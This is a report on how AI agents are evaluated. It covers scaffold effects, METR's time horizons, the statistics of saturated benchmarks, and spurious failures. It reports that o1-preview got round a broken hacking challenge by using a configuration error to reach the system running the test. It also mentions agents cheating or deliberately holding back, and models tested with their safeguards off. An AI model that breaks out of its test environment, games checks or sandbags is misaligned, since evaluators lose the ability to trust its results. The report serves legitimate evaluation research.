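All these scores use the original grading. Each comes from a single run, so the four tasks that Opus 4.1 lost could be chance, but the 16 that Opus 4.5 gained are too many for chance to explain. With a larger allowance for reasoning, which ought to help, Opus 4.1 also scored no more than 42% in any scaffold on the leaderboard.

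The table also shows why it's hard to attribute the gain to the scaffold alone. Opus 4.5 solved four fewer tasks than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but 16 more in Claude Code. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that Anthropic's new model was no better than its old one.

### No difference on METR's tasks

METR already had time horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and for GPT-5 in Triframe. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, with messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left. Staff read the runs in which the commercial scaffolds did much worse to check whether the setup was at fault. METR re-scored correct answers that had failed because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also checked the runs for cheating.

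METR compared scaffolds using a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to estimate how much a result would vary. A clearly better scaffold would come out ahead in nearly every redraw. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of redraws, which is almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in 14.5%, which is some evidence that Triframe is better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

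Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task, and its score in Claude Code was still rising near that limit. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The comparison is good evidence against a huge effect from the scaffold, but it can't rule out a moderate one. METR's versions of the two products were rough, and it thinks that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, might help moderately. METR also didn't use OpenAI's version of GPT-5 trained for Codex. It doubted that this version would more than double the horizon, but for a model whose success rate falls with task length as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, even a doubling would raise the chance of success on a task at the old horizon from 50% to 67%.

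### Why did the same model give two answers?

The HAL team wasn't sure why Claude Code helped so much. One hypothesis was that Anthropic had tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with it. That fits the table, where the two 4.5 models gained the most. But such tuning should also have helped on METR's software tasks, where Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code.

Evidence from newer models is mixed on whether a model does best in its own developer's scaffold. *EvoX* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra did best in Codex. The paper introduces a rival scaffold, so the researchers had no reason to exaggerate the success of others. Liu and Han found almost no such advantage for Claude Opus 5.5. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode, an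 open-source scaffold. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code led by about two points, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Two further studies asked models to build or improve scaffolds for other AI systems. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found that models did better in their own maker's scaffold than in OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons, and better than in mini-SWE-agent in 6 of 20. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found a small advantage for models working in their own maker's scaffold, but it was statistically unreliable and reversed for some models.

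Training can tie a model to a scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) tested four open models that developers had fine-tuned on records of agents at work. Every one did worse in at least one scaffold it hadn't trained on, and Liu and Han put the largest loss at 29 points. Before this fine-tuning, the models varied less, though one still ranged from 8% to 29% across four scaffolds. These are small models with narrow extra training, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a frontier model.

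The HAL team also hypothesized that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but now got in the way of stronger ones. Opus 4.5 did score below Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but only by four tasks. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) provides a clearer case of a scaffold that helps one model and hinders another. A scaffold built for a model called Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model, by 12 points on software security tasks. Age alone doesn't make a scaffold harmful, however. Liu and Han ran Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and its score on the 45 hard tasks was within one task of its score in the current release. A direct test of the HAL team's hypothesis would be to delete CORE-Agent's instructions and run Opus 4.5 again.

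METR's explanation for its result is that people mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas its runs had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report offering to do more "if you want". Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, realised at the last step that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In another task, it used most of its limited queries on an automated script that didn't print the results. Claude Code probably failed some of METR's tasks because of such behaviour. But Opus 4.5 did very well on CORE-Bench, which has no user either.

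The most likely explanation for the different results is that METR and HAL compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. METR used ReAct, a simple loop that already suited Opus 4.5, while HAL used CORE-Agent, which apparently suited it badly. If so, the jump on CORE-Bench mostly reflects how much CORE-Agent was holding the model back, and ReAct would have recovered much of the same gain. Running Opus 4.5 in ReAct on CORE-Bench would test this.

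### A poor scaffold costs more than a good one adds

Several 2026 studies fit that explanation. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and also repeated runs unchanged. On the 45 hard tasks, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did switching scaffolds. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%. No scaffold was consistently best across the seven models.

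*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tried three alternatives to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, with each of four models. None of the 12 combinations improved on mini-SWE-agent, and five were clearly worse, by up to 29 points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between three open-source scaffolds, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from chance.

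These scaffolds do change how many tokens a model uses and how much it costs to run. In Vats and Golev's comparison, the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Liu and Han found that one model cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Under a tight token limit, a scaffold that uses more tokens could therefore lower a model's score, even if it would make no difference with plenty of tokens.

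Some gaps are much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small set of software repairs in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for such work, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. According to *Mingbird* (2026), a study found that the scaffold moved a single model's score on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, by up to 28 points.

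A poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can lower scores even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73% with a full adapter. An evaluator who saw only the 19% score might have attributed it to the model.

Smaller faults affect particular models. OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. With Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model that often wrote long responses, 34 OpenCode runs ended that way and 33 of them failed. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on that model, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. An evaluator therefore can't choose the best scaffold for one model from another model's results.

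Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on which models are best (higher numbers mean closer agreement). It estimated agreement at 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from near zero to 0.58. Still, the differences between good scaffolds, which are small in coding, may not be small for agents that browse the web or operate a computer through its screen.

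### A better scaffold or the next model?

Waiting for the next model has usually brought a larger gain than changing a scaffold that already works. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's suite, whether it ran in ReAct or Claude Code. As Cotra notes, Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, came out only two and a half months later. The interval around that figure is wide, so the true gain could be much smaller, but no scaffold METR tried came close to the central estimate.

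Software benchmarks show a similar pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scored 77%. Across three scaffolds, results for Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73% to 78%, and part of that range reflects the difference between the two models. The scaffold mattered more for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, which scored from 23% to 39% depending on the scaffold.

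*Beyond the Model* (2026) suggests that the change happens because a weak model benefits from a scaffold that breaks the work into steps, while a strong model can solve many of the same tasks with a command line. The benefit doesn't fall steadily as models get stronger, though, because the weakest models can't reliably use a complicated scaffold.

A new model doesn't always improve results much. In Claude Code, Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, and Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37. On CORE-Bench, switching to Opus 4.5 improved results only in the new scaffold, not in CORE-Agent.

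### Gains without retraining

The idea that people could get much more out of an existing model is older than these products. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed what they called post-training enhancements. These include scaffolds, prompts, tools, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning, which is a small amount of further training. To compare gains on different tests, they converted each into a compute-equivalent gain:

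$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here *C* is the computation used to train the original model, and *C′* is the computation needed to train a model that matches the enhanced one without the enhancement. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, so its gain on those tests was more than 20.

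Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures don't mean that a scaffold made a model five times more capable. Many of the gains applied to a single kind of task, and all were taken from other people's papers. LATS, the agent they used as their scaffolding example, had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but used about 80 times as much computation per problem, so part of its advantage came from the extra computation.

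METR (2024) tested how much further training and better scaffolding improved agents built on GPT-4, using 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's further training of the base model raised the success rate from about 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the rate to 38%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents of the time did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold.

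METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. Its estimate of the possible gain may have been too high, but it may also have been too low, partly because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface and left many obvious techniques untried. The figures are dated, but later work on coding agents has largely supported the conclusion. The big jumps in capability since then have mostly come with new models, whose developers train them to use tools and work through long tasks.

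### Is there an overhang?

Critics say METR's scaffolds lag behind commercial ones and that its chart therefore understates the best available agents. They point out that many programmers saw a leap in what AI could do for them in late 2025 and credited much of it to Claude Code and Codex. Evaluators also have far fewer engineers to spend on scaffolds than the companies that sell them. METR had tried the commercial products several times since April 2025, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had seen no major improvement, though some critics thought it had never tried them.

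METR replies that those products serve people who check in on the work, while its own tests measure what an agent does alone. Both sides could be right, because a scaffold that shows its plan and asks good questions may make a programmer much faster without enabling the agent to finish longer tasks alone. If so, the programmers' experience is poor evidence that METR has underestimated autonomy. METR's case would be stronger with evidence from polished versions of the products and more recent models, and Liu and Han's results for Opus 5.5 provide some of that evidence.

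The wider dispute is about the size of the "overhang", the abilities that models already have but nobody has yet drawn out. Those who think it is large argue that users discovered most of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, and that companies now move on to the next model before they have fully explored the last. If they are right, a model could already be past a danger threshold despite scoring below it in tests. Sceptics reply that modern training rewards models for completing tasks much like those in the tests, so a clever scaffold can add little. Some of them accept that models may still have untapped ability on messy work whose results are hard to check.

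For coding scaffolds, the evidence favours those who doubt that newer scaffolds uncover much hidden ability. Liu and Han cite a study that ran one model in 35 consecutive releases of a scaffold. The model's score didn't improve significantly, while its token use nearly doubled. If engineers were steadily uncovering hidden ability, the later releases should have raised the score.

The best evidence for an overhang comes from scaffolds made for one model and one kind of work. *Reinforcement Building* describes a system that automatically rewrites a scaffold based on the model's attempts at a few hundred training tasks. Its scaffold for Gemma-4-31B, a Google open-weight model, raised Gemma's success rate on security tasks by 32 points. The scaffold built for a different model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, raised Gemma's rate by 24.5 points, mostly because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma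 lacked. Part of what looks like hidden ability was therefore knowledge that the scaffold supplied. This distinction matters little for safety, since anyone with such a scaffold would have the more capable agent.

An evaluator worried about overhang might report each model's best result from several scaffolds, but this would inflate scores because the best of several noisy results is partly luck. If a repeat run changes 13% of outcomes on a 45-task test, as Liu and Han found, the best of three equally good scaffolds will score about three points too high on average. METR, whose options now include Claude Code and Codex, avoids this by choosing each model's scaffold on a separate development set.

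Scaffold comparisons also need tasks that the model doesn't already solve. On Liu and Han's 391 easier tasks, Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three scaffolds, so even a perfect scaffold could have raised the best score by only about five points.

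## What can a test say once models solve its hardest tasks?

A test is saturated once the best models mostly solve its hardest tasks. It can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but not that the model goes no further, which has to be shown in an inability argument. METR's suite is the best-documented case, because METR has published its data and others have reanalysed it.

### How METR ran short of long tasks

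At the end of January 2026, METR revised its suite to try to keep it hard enough to measure new models. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removals and updates were due to confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

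Adding more long tasks made the estimates more precise. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon rose only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, but the top of its 95% interval fell from 21 hours to 12. Some other horizons changed a lot, even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR also switched to new testing software, but it attributes most of the change to the new tasks and random noise.

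The improvement didn't last long. Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at 11 hours 59 minutes, with the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours mentioned earlier. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the data that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten at least some of the time, and failed the other five on every attempt.

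In May, METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's suite had five tasks that long, and none over 30 hours. The same day, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, so the suite could hardly show which model was better, although Mythos Preview had done clearly better than Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack.

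### What five tasks can tell an evaluator

The time-horizon formula shows how little a handful of long tasks can settle. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of its own statistical choices, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. To get the slope *β* from the two horizons, rearrange the formula:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(h_{50}/h_{80})} = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(719/70)} \approx 0.6$$

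Here *h*₅₀ and *h*₈₀ are the two horizons in minutes. The table compares a model that has this slope and a 12-hour horizon to an imaginary model that has the same slope and a 24-hour horizon.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, 12-hour horizon | Predicted success, 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 87% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 56% |
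| 30 hours | 37% | 47% |

One model's horizon is twice the other's, but their predicted success rates never differ by more than about 10 percentage points. On five 16-hour tasks, the model with the shorter horizon should pass 2.3 on average and the other 2.8. Even a perfect score would be less than three times as likely with the longer horizon as with the shorter one. An evaluator would need roughly 150 independent 16-hour tasks to tell a 46% success rate from a 56% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

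Running the same five tasks many times is a poor substitute for testing more tasks. Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on a task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates the fitted curves predict, that figure would have been about 60%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and further runs don't reduce it.

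The difficulty would be smaller if success fell with task length as quickly for Opus 4.6 as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose slope was close to 1. The predicted rates at 16 hours would then be 43% and 60%. The shallow slope for Opus 4.6 therefore causes much of the difficulty, and there are reasons to think it is partly an artefact of METR's analysis.

### Does saturation push the estimates down?

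A ceiling lowers some kinds of score. If two models both pass 98% of a test, but one could also have passed a much harder test, the percentages don't show that model's advantage. A saturated suite may not understate time horizons in the same way.

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, because METR reads it from a curve that continues past the longest task. If a model passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. When METR relabelled all tasks longer than eight hours as eight-hour tasks, recent models' horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours, now the longest task length in the data. A horizon near or above the length of the longest tasks is partly an extrapolation, which could be too high or too low.

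METR's worst known mistake in measuring strong models made their horizons too high. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure included regularization, a penalty on extreme values, which it applied to the slope. This made every curve shallower than the data warranted. Nearly all the tasks that METR can give a strong model are shorter than the model's horizon, so a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. For weak models, the effect tended to go the other way. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

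Failures on trivial tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, which makes the fitted curve shallower. METR demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Taken literally, the original curve implies that Opus 4.6 succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 20 seconds or less.

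METR tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve and also varied the data. The results for Opus 4.6 show how much the headline figure depends on these choices. Some of the results are approximate because they are calculated from METR's published percentage changes.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
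| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with that adjustment | 5 h 20 min | about 1 h |

METR normally fits a separate slope to each model, but a single slope shared across models predicted best in its comparison of methods. METR tested each method by hiding a family of similar tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted the hidden results. On that evidence, the shared-slope estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 is better than 12 hours, though it is still well inside the published interval.

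Fithian also used a shared slope, but replaced METR's straight line with the flexible curve described earlier. This substantially changed the results for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, but for the strongest models the two versions nearly coincided. The reanalysis therefore gives no sign that METR's straight line understates the capability of frontier models, at least within the range of METR's tasks.

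#### When a few tasks carry the result

The drop to about seven hours on private tasks comes from a small part of the suite. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 passed four of the five between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 passed the same four between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. The model's time horizon would have been much shorter if the suite had contained fewer of them.

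The pseudonymous critic shash42 had warned about this kind of sensitivity in December 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for new models at the time, so one or two extra successes would raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies were already training their models to do. The post argues that a company improving its models at commercially useful work would raise their horizons by more than their general ability had improved, even if it wasn't training for METR's chart. METR's result for Opus 4.6 fits this concern, although an unusual strength in optimisation is still a real capability.

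#### Errors in the human times

Errors in the task lengths also matter more for the longest tasks in the suite. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Suppose some ten-hour tasks are labeled as 20 hours and others as five. The tasks with the longest labels will include a disproportionate number of overestimates, so a model that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed.

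To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to no error. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%. The method is rough, and METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The correction for failed human attempts, which ErnestScribbler put at 28–47%, goes in the opposite direction. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.6, simple multiplication would put its horizon at about 10 or 11 hours, close to the uncorrected estimate. A proper estimate would require fitting both corrections together, since they use some of the same data.

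Saturation has made METR's 50% horizons very uncertain, but these results don't support the idea that it has pushed them down, since most of the alternatives that METR tried gave lower figures for recent models. But reasonable changes to the curve raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Correcting for errors in task length would perhaps add another 20%, though using only private tasks tends to lower these horizons. METR's own analysis therefore gives some statistical support to the view that its chart understates the length of tasks agents can do fairly reliably.

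Saturation can also mislead in a simpler way. METR described Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" 16 hours, and a chart that leaves out "at least" presents this lower bound as an estimate.

### Why nobody just writes longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, and METR wrote in February that it had to. But a long task can't just be many short ones put together. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a manager could give them to a thousand people. Its example of a task that takes many hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones. Whoever writes the task also has to make it self-contained, so that a newcomer can do it, and write a program that recognises any correct solution. The 53 updates in January show how often tasks need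 repair.

Timing people on the tasks is the other large expense. METR typically gets about four attempts per task from skilled professionals. For a 16-hour task, that is 64 hours of paid work, and METR can use only the attempts that succeed. At that rate, the 150 tasks needed to distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one would take 9,600 hours, nearly five years of full-time work for one person.

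METR has mostly avoided this cost by estimating how long its longest tasks take people. It had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than before it expanded the suite. Staff or outside experts estimated the rest. Across the whole suite, only 29% of tasks lacked a valid human time. Given the error METR reports for such estimates, a task labelled 16 hours might well take a person anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. Long tasks with estimated times would fill the empty end of the chart, but their positions on it would be uncertain.

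An evaluator could instead stop measuring difficulty in human hours. Fithian also estimates each model's ability from the pattern of passes and failures, using item-response theory, the statistical method examiners use to put students and questions on one scale. On this scale, a task is hard if strong models fail it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI progress, uses a similar approach to combine many benchmarks, so a harder test can replace an old one as models come to solve most of its tasks. The disadvantage is that the results have no natural unit, so a score of 150 means little to a minister or a company board, whereas most people understand "a task that takes an expert two days".

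Measuring performance at a higher reliability threshold is also difficult. Even if a model succeeds more than half the time on every task in a suite, the suite could in principle still measure the task length at which its success rate drops below 99%. METR says that this would take many more very short tasks, with more reliable human completion times, and that a few broken tasks could dominate the result. If the scoring program is wrong on 1% of runs, a perfect model will appear to fail 1% of the time.

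### A longer scale and a faster trend

In November, METR introduced a set of longer tasks called TH2, and Kinniment and colleagues reported that the frontier time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold under METR's original trend, in which it doubled about every seven months.

Some of that difference could come from the choice of tasks and period. When METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models' horizons went down and newer ones' went up. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two Time Horizon 1.1 estimates and inside the 95% interval around the 131-day estimate (107 to 161 days). It therefore fits the fast growth METR had already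 measured and isn't strong evidence of further acceleration.

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons used to calculate them. They changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time. But if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and true horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. This hasn't been tested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

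Fithian warns that difficulty might not keep rising with human time as it has so far. Beyond a day, it could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. A two-week task might be mostly steady work that an agent can do once it has learned to do two days of it, so horizons would rise sharply after a modest improvement in the model. But if keeping a project coherent gets much harder as the project grows, horizons could stall while models continued to improve.

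The speed of progress limits how much any extension can achieve. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, making a suite's longest tasks twice as long adds less than four months before models catch up. When METR began planning an extension in February, the best horizon was about 12 hours. Tenfold growth in a year would raise that to 120 hours, or three working weeks, and having four people attempt one task of that length would take twelve weeks of work in total.

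### Whole programs and whole networks

Some evaluators have turned to tasks so large that they never expected to time anyone on them. One example is MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test mentioned earlier. It avoids part of the work of writing long tasks, because existing software supplies a large, coherent project and evaluators can check the agent's version against the original's behaviour. How long the project would take a human remains a guess, because few evaluators can pay several engineers to spend weeks rebuilding a program that already works.

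Projects on this scale suggest that the best agents can sometimes go far beyond their measured horizons. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer), or moved a very large game to a new platform. She thinks these projects would take people many weeks or months. The agents' work had flaws but was better than a naive reading of their horizons would have suggested. All these projects had very precise specifications, which make it easy for an agent to see what is still wrong. They are good evidence about that kind of work but much weaker evidence about projects with vague goals. They were also selected because they succeeded, whereas a 50% horizon is meant to describe an ordinary task of a given length.

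In cybersecurity, AISI responded to rising scores by building harder simulated networks, but models soon caught up. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, the hardest of these networks, without human help in every run that finished. The network was hardened against attack, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded on it. No model had completed The Last Ones, a smaller and weakly defended network, until April.

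Within a few releases, models went from failing Zero Energy to solving it, with few results in between. While GPT-5.6 Sol was failing, the network gave AISI some evidence of an upper limit on what models could do. Now that two models succeed every time, their success rates can't show which is the better attacker or how much harder a network either could handle. AISI can still compare costs, and the median for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A cheaper attack matters to anyone defending a network, but it doesn't show what the model could do against a better defence.

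The successes need qualifying because AISI ran both models with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The setup error mentioned earlier also gave the models extra access at the start, so the runs don't prove that either could have broken in from the planned starting point. This error made the test easier, but setup errors can also cause a capable agent to fail.

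## Do agents fail tests for reasons other than inability?

Besides spurious failures, which the test setup causes, an agent can get a zero because it refused the task, cheated, or deliberately held back. In the results, all of these look the same as a failure from lack of ability.

### Broken tasks

In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on 170 tasks and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Staff read many failed runs from an earlier version of the model. Some failures seemed genuine, but others came from tasks that had ambiguous instructions or assumed the agent could do something its setup didn't allow. When METR repeated the calculation without seven problem tasks it had identified, the estimate rose 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes.

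That change is small compared with the 95% interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the faulty tasks had made both models look weaker without affecting the comparison between them. Faults like these matter less for tracking the rate of progress than for setting an upper limit on what a model can do.

The higher figure may be too high, because METR looked for faults only in failed runs, a procedure it called "highly biased". A faulty task can also let an agent pass too easily, and reading only the failed runs won't reveal that. Repairs on the development set largely avoid this bias, because staff make them before they see the model's results on the main test.

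Broken tasks make evaluations understate models' abilities more as the models improve. If 4% of the tasks in a suite are impossible for any agent, they account for a tenth of the failures of a model that fails 40% of the tasks, but half the failures of a model that fails 8%. METR's data show a similar effect for an imaginary agent that matches the best result any model achieved on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problem tasks, a rise of 56%. Both figures are too high for any real agent, because they combine the luckiest runs and may include cheating. But they suggest that the same faults would distort a very strong agent's results about twice as much. The grading errors on CORE-Bench fit this pattern, since they became obvious only when Opus 4.5 began solving most of the tasks.

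Sometimes a model passes a task that should have been impossible. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* describes a hacking challenge given to o1-preview in 2024, in which a bug had stopped the target computer from starting. While looking for the target, the model found that a configuration error gave it access to the system running the test. It used that access to start a new copy of the target and read out the hidden text. Most agents would have failed, and an evaluator might have blamed the model instead of the bug. Scoring the run as an ordinary success would also be wrong, because although the workaround took considerable skill, the model never found the weakness that the challenge was designed around.

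### Two weeks with o1-preview

METR's evaluation of o1-preview is the best-known example of evaluators running out of time to adapt to a new model. METR received an early version on 26 August 2024 and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and its testing ended on 9 September. In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than existing public models. It seemed better than them at planning and writing code in one step, but it struggled to use tools and to respond when something went wrong.

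METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having the model choose among several actions at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model. It also made some progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks, although problems with the speed of OpenAI's service made that comparison imprecise.

METR concluded that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound" o1-preview's capabilities. A little work on the scaffold had improved the results substantially, so more work might have improved them further. Many of the remaining failures also looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. METR expected that more inference compute or a little fine-tuning would also raise the results.

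Failures that look fixable may be hard to fix. METR defined spurious failures broadly, and one of its researchers estimated from earlier models that a little effort would fix about half of them. Even so, the range of possible scores is wide. If an agent fails 60% of its tasks and two-thirds of those failures look spurious, fixing half of the spurious ones would raise its success rate from 40% to 60%.

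Evaluators who get early access may also be testing a weaker version than the one the public gets. OpenAI gave two versions of o1-preview 12 attempts at each of its hacking challenges. The near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither solved any at college level. The American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an early version of o1, the successor to o1-preview (US AISI, 2024). That version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which the institutes tried to fix.

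METR was still short of time when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received one version of the model on the 4th and another on the 7th, and learned on the 11th that the second was final. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. But the model was similar to GPT-5, which METR had already studied. The model's score also roughly matched METR's impressions and the model's results on other benchmarks, which made a large hidden fault in the setup less likely.

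By September 2026, METR's own tests had become a smaller part of some evaluations. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. A fault in one of METR's tasks is less likely to change a conclusion based on so many sources, but METR has to trust the company's elicitation.

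### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and tests of dangerous abilities often consist of such requests. If a model refuses to attack a simulated network, the evaluator records a failure without learning whether the attack would have worked. The refusal shows what an ordinary user is likely to get, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do for someone who finds a jailbreak, or for company staff who can use a version without the usual safety training.

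In OpenAI's 2024 tests, refusals lowered o1-preview's results on some parts of the agentic tasks. OpenAI also tested a version without the additional safety training, and its chart of agentic results showed the higher of the two versions' pass rates. Reporting the higher rate is a sensible way to look for hidden ability, though it slightly inflates scores, as picking the best of several scaffolds does. On the hacking challenges, the final safety-trained version did about as well as the other, so refusals apparently had little effect there.

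Outside evaluators now sometimes get a similar version. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to what it called a "railfree" version as well as the final one. Such access has become more important for tests of dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and they sometimes interfere with harmless work. Cyber tests of the public product would therefore measure the safeguards as well as the model.

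### When a pass is a cheat

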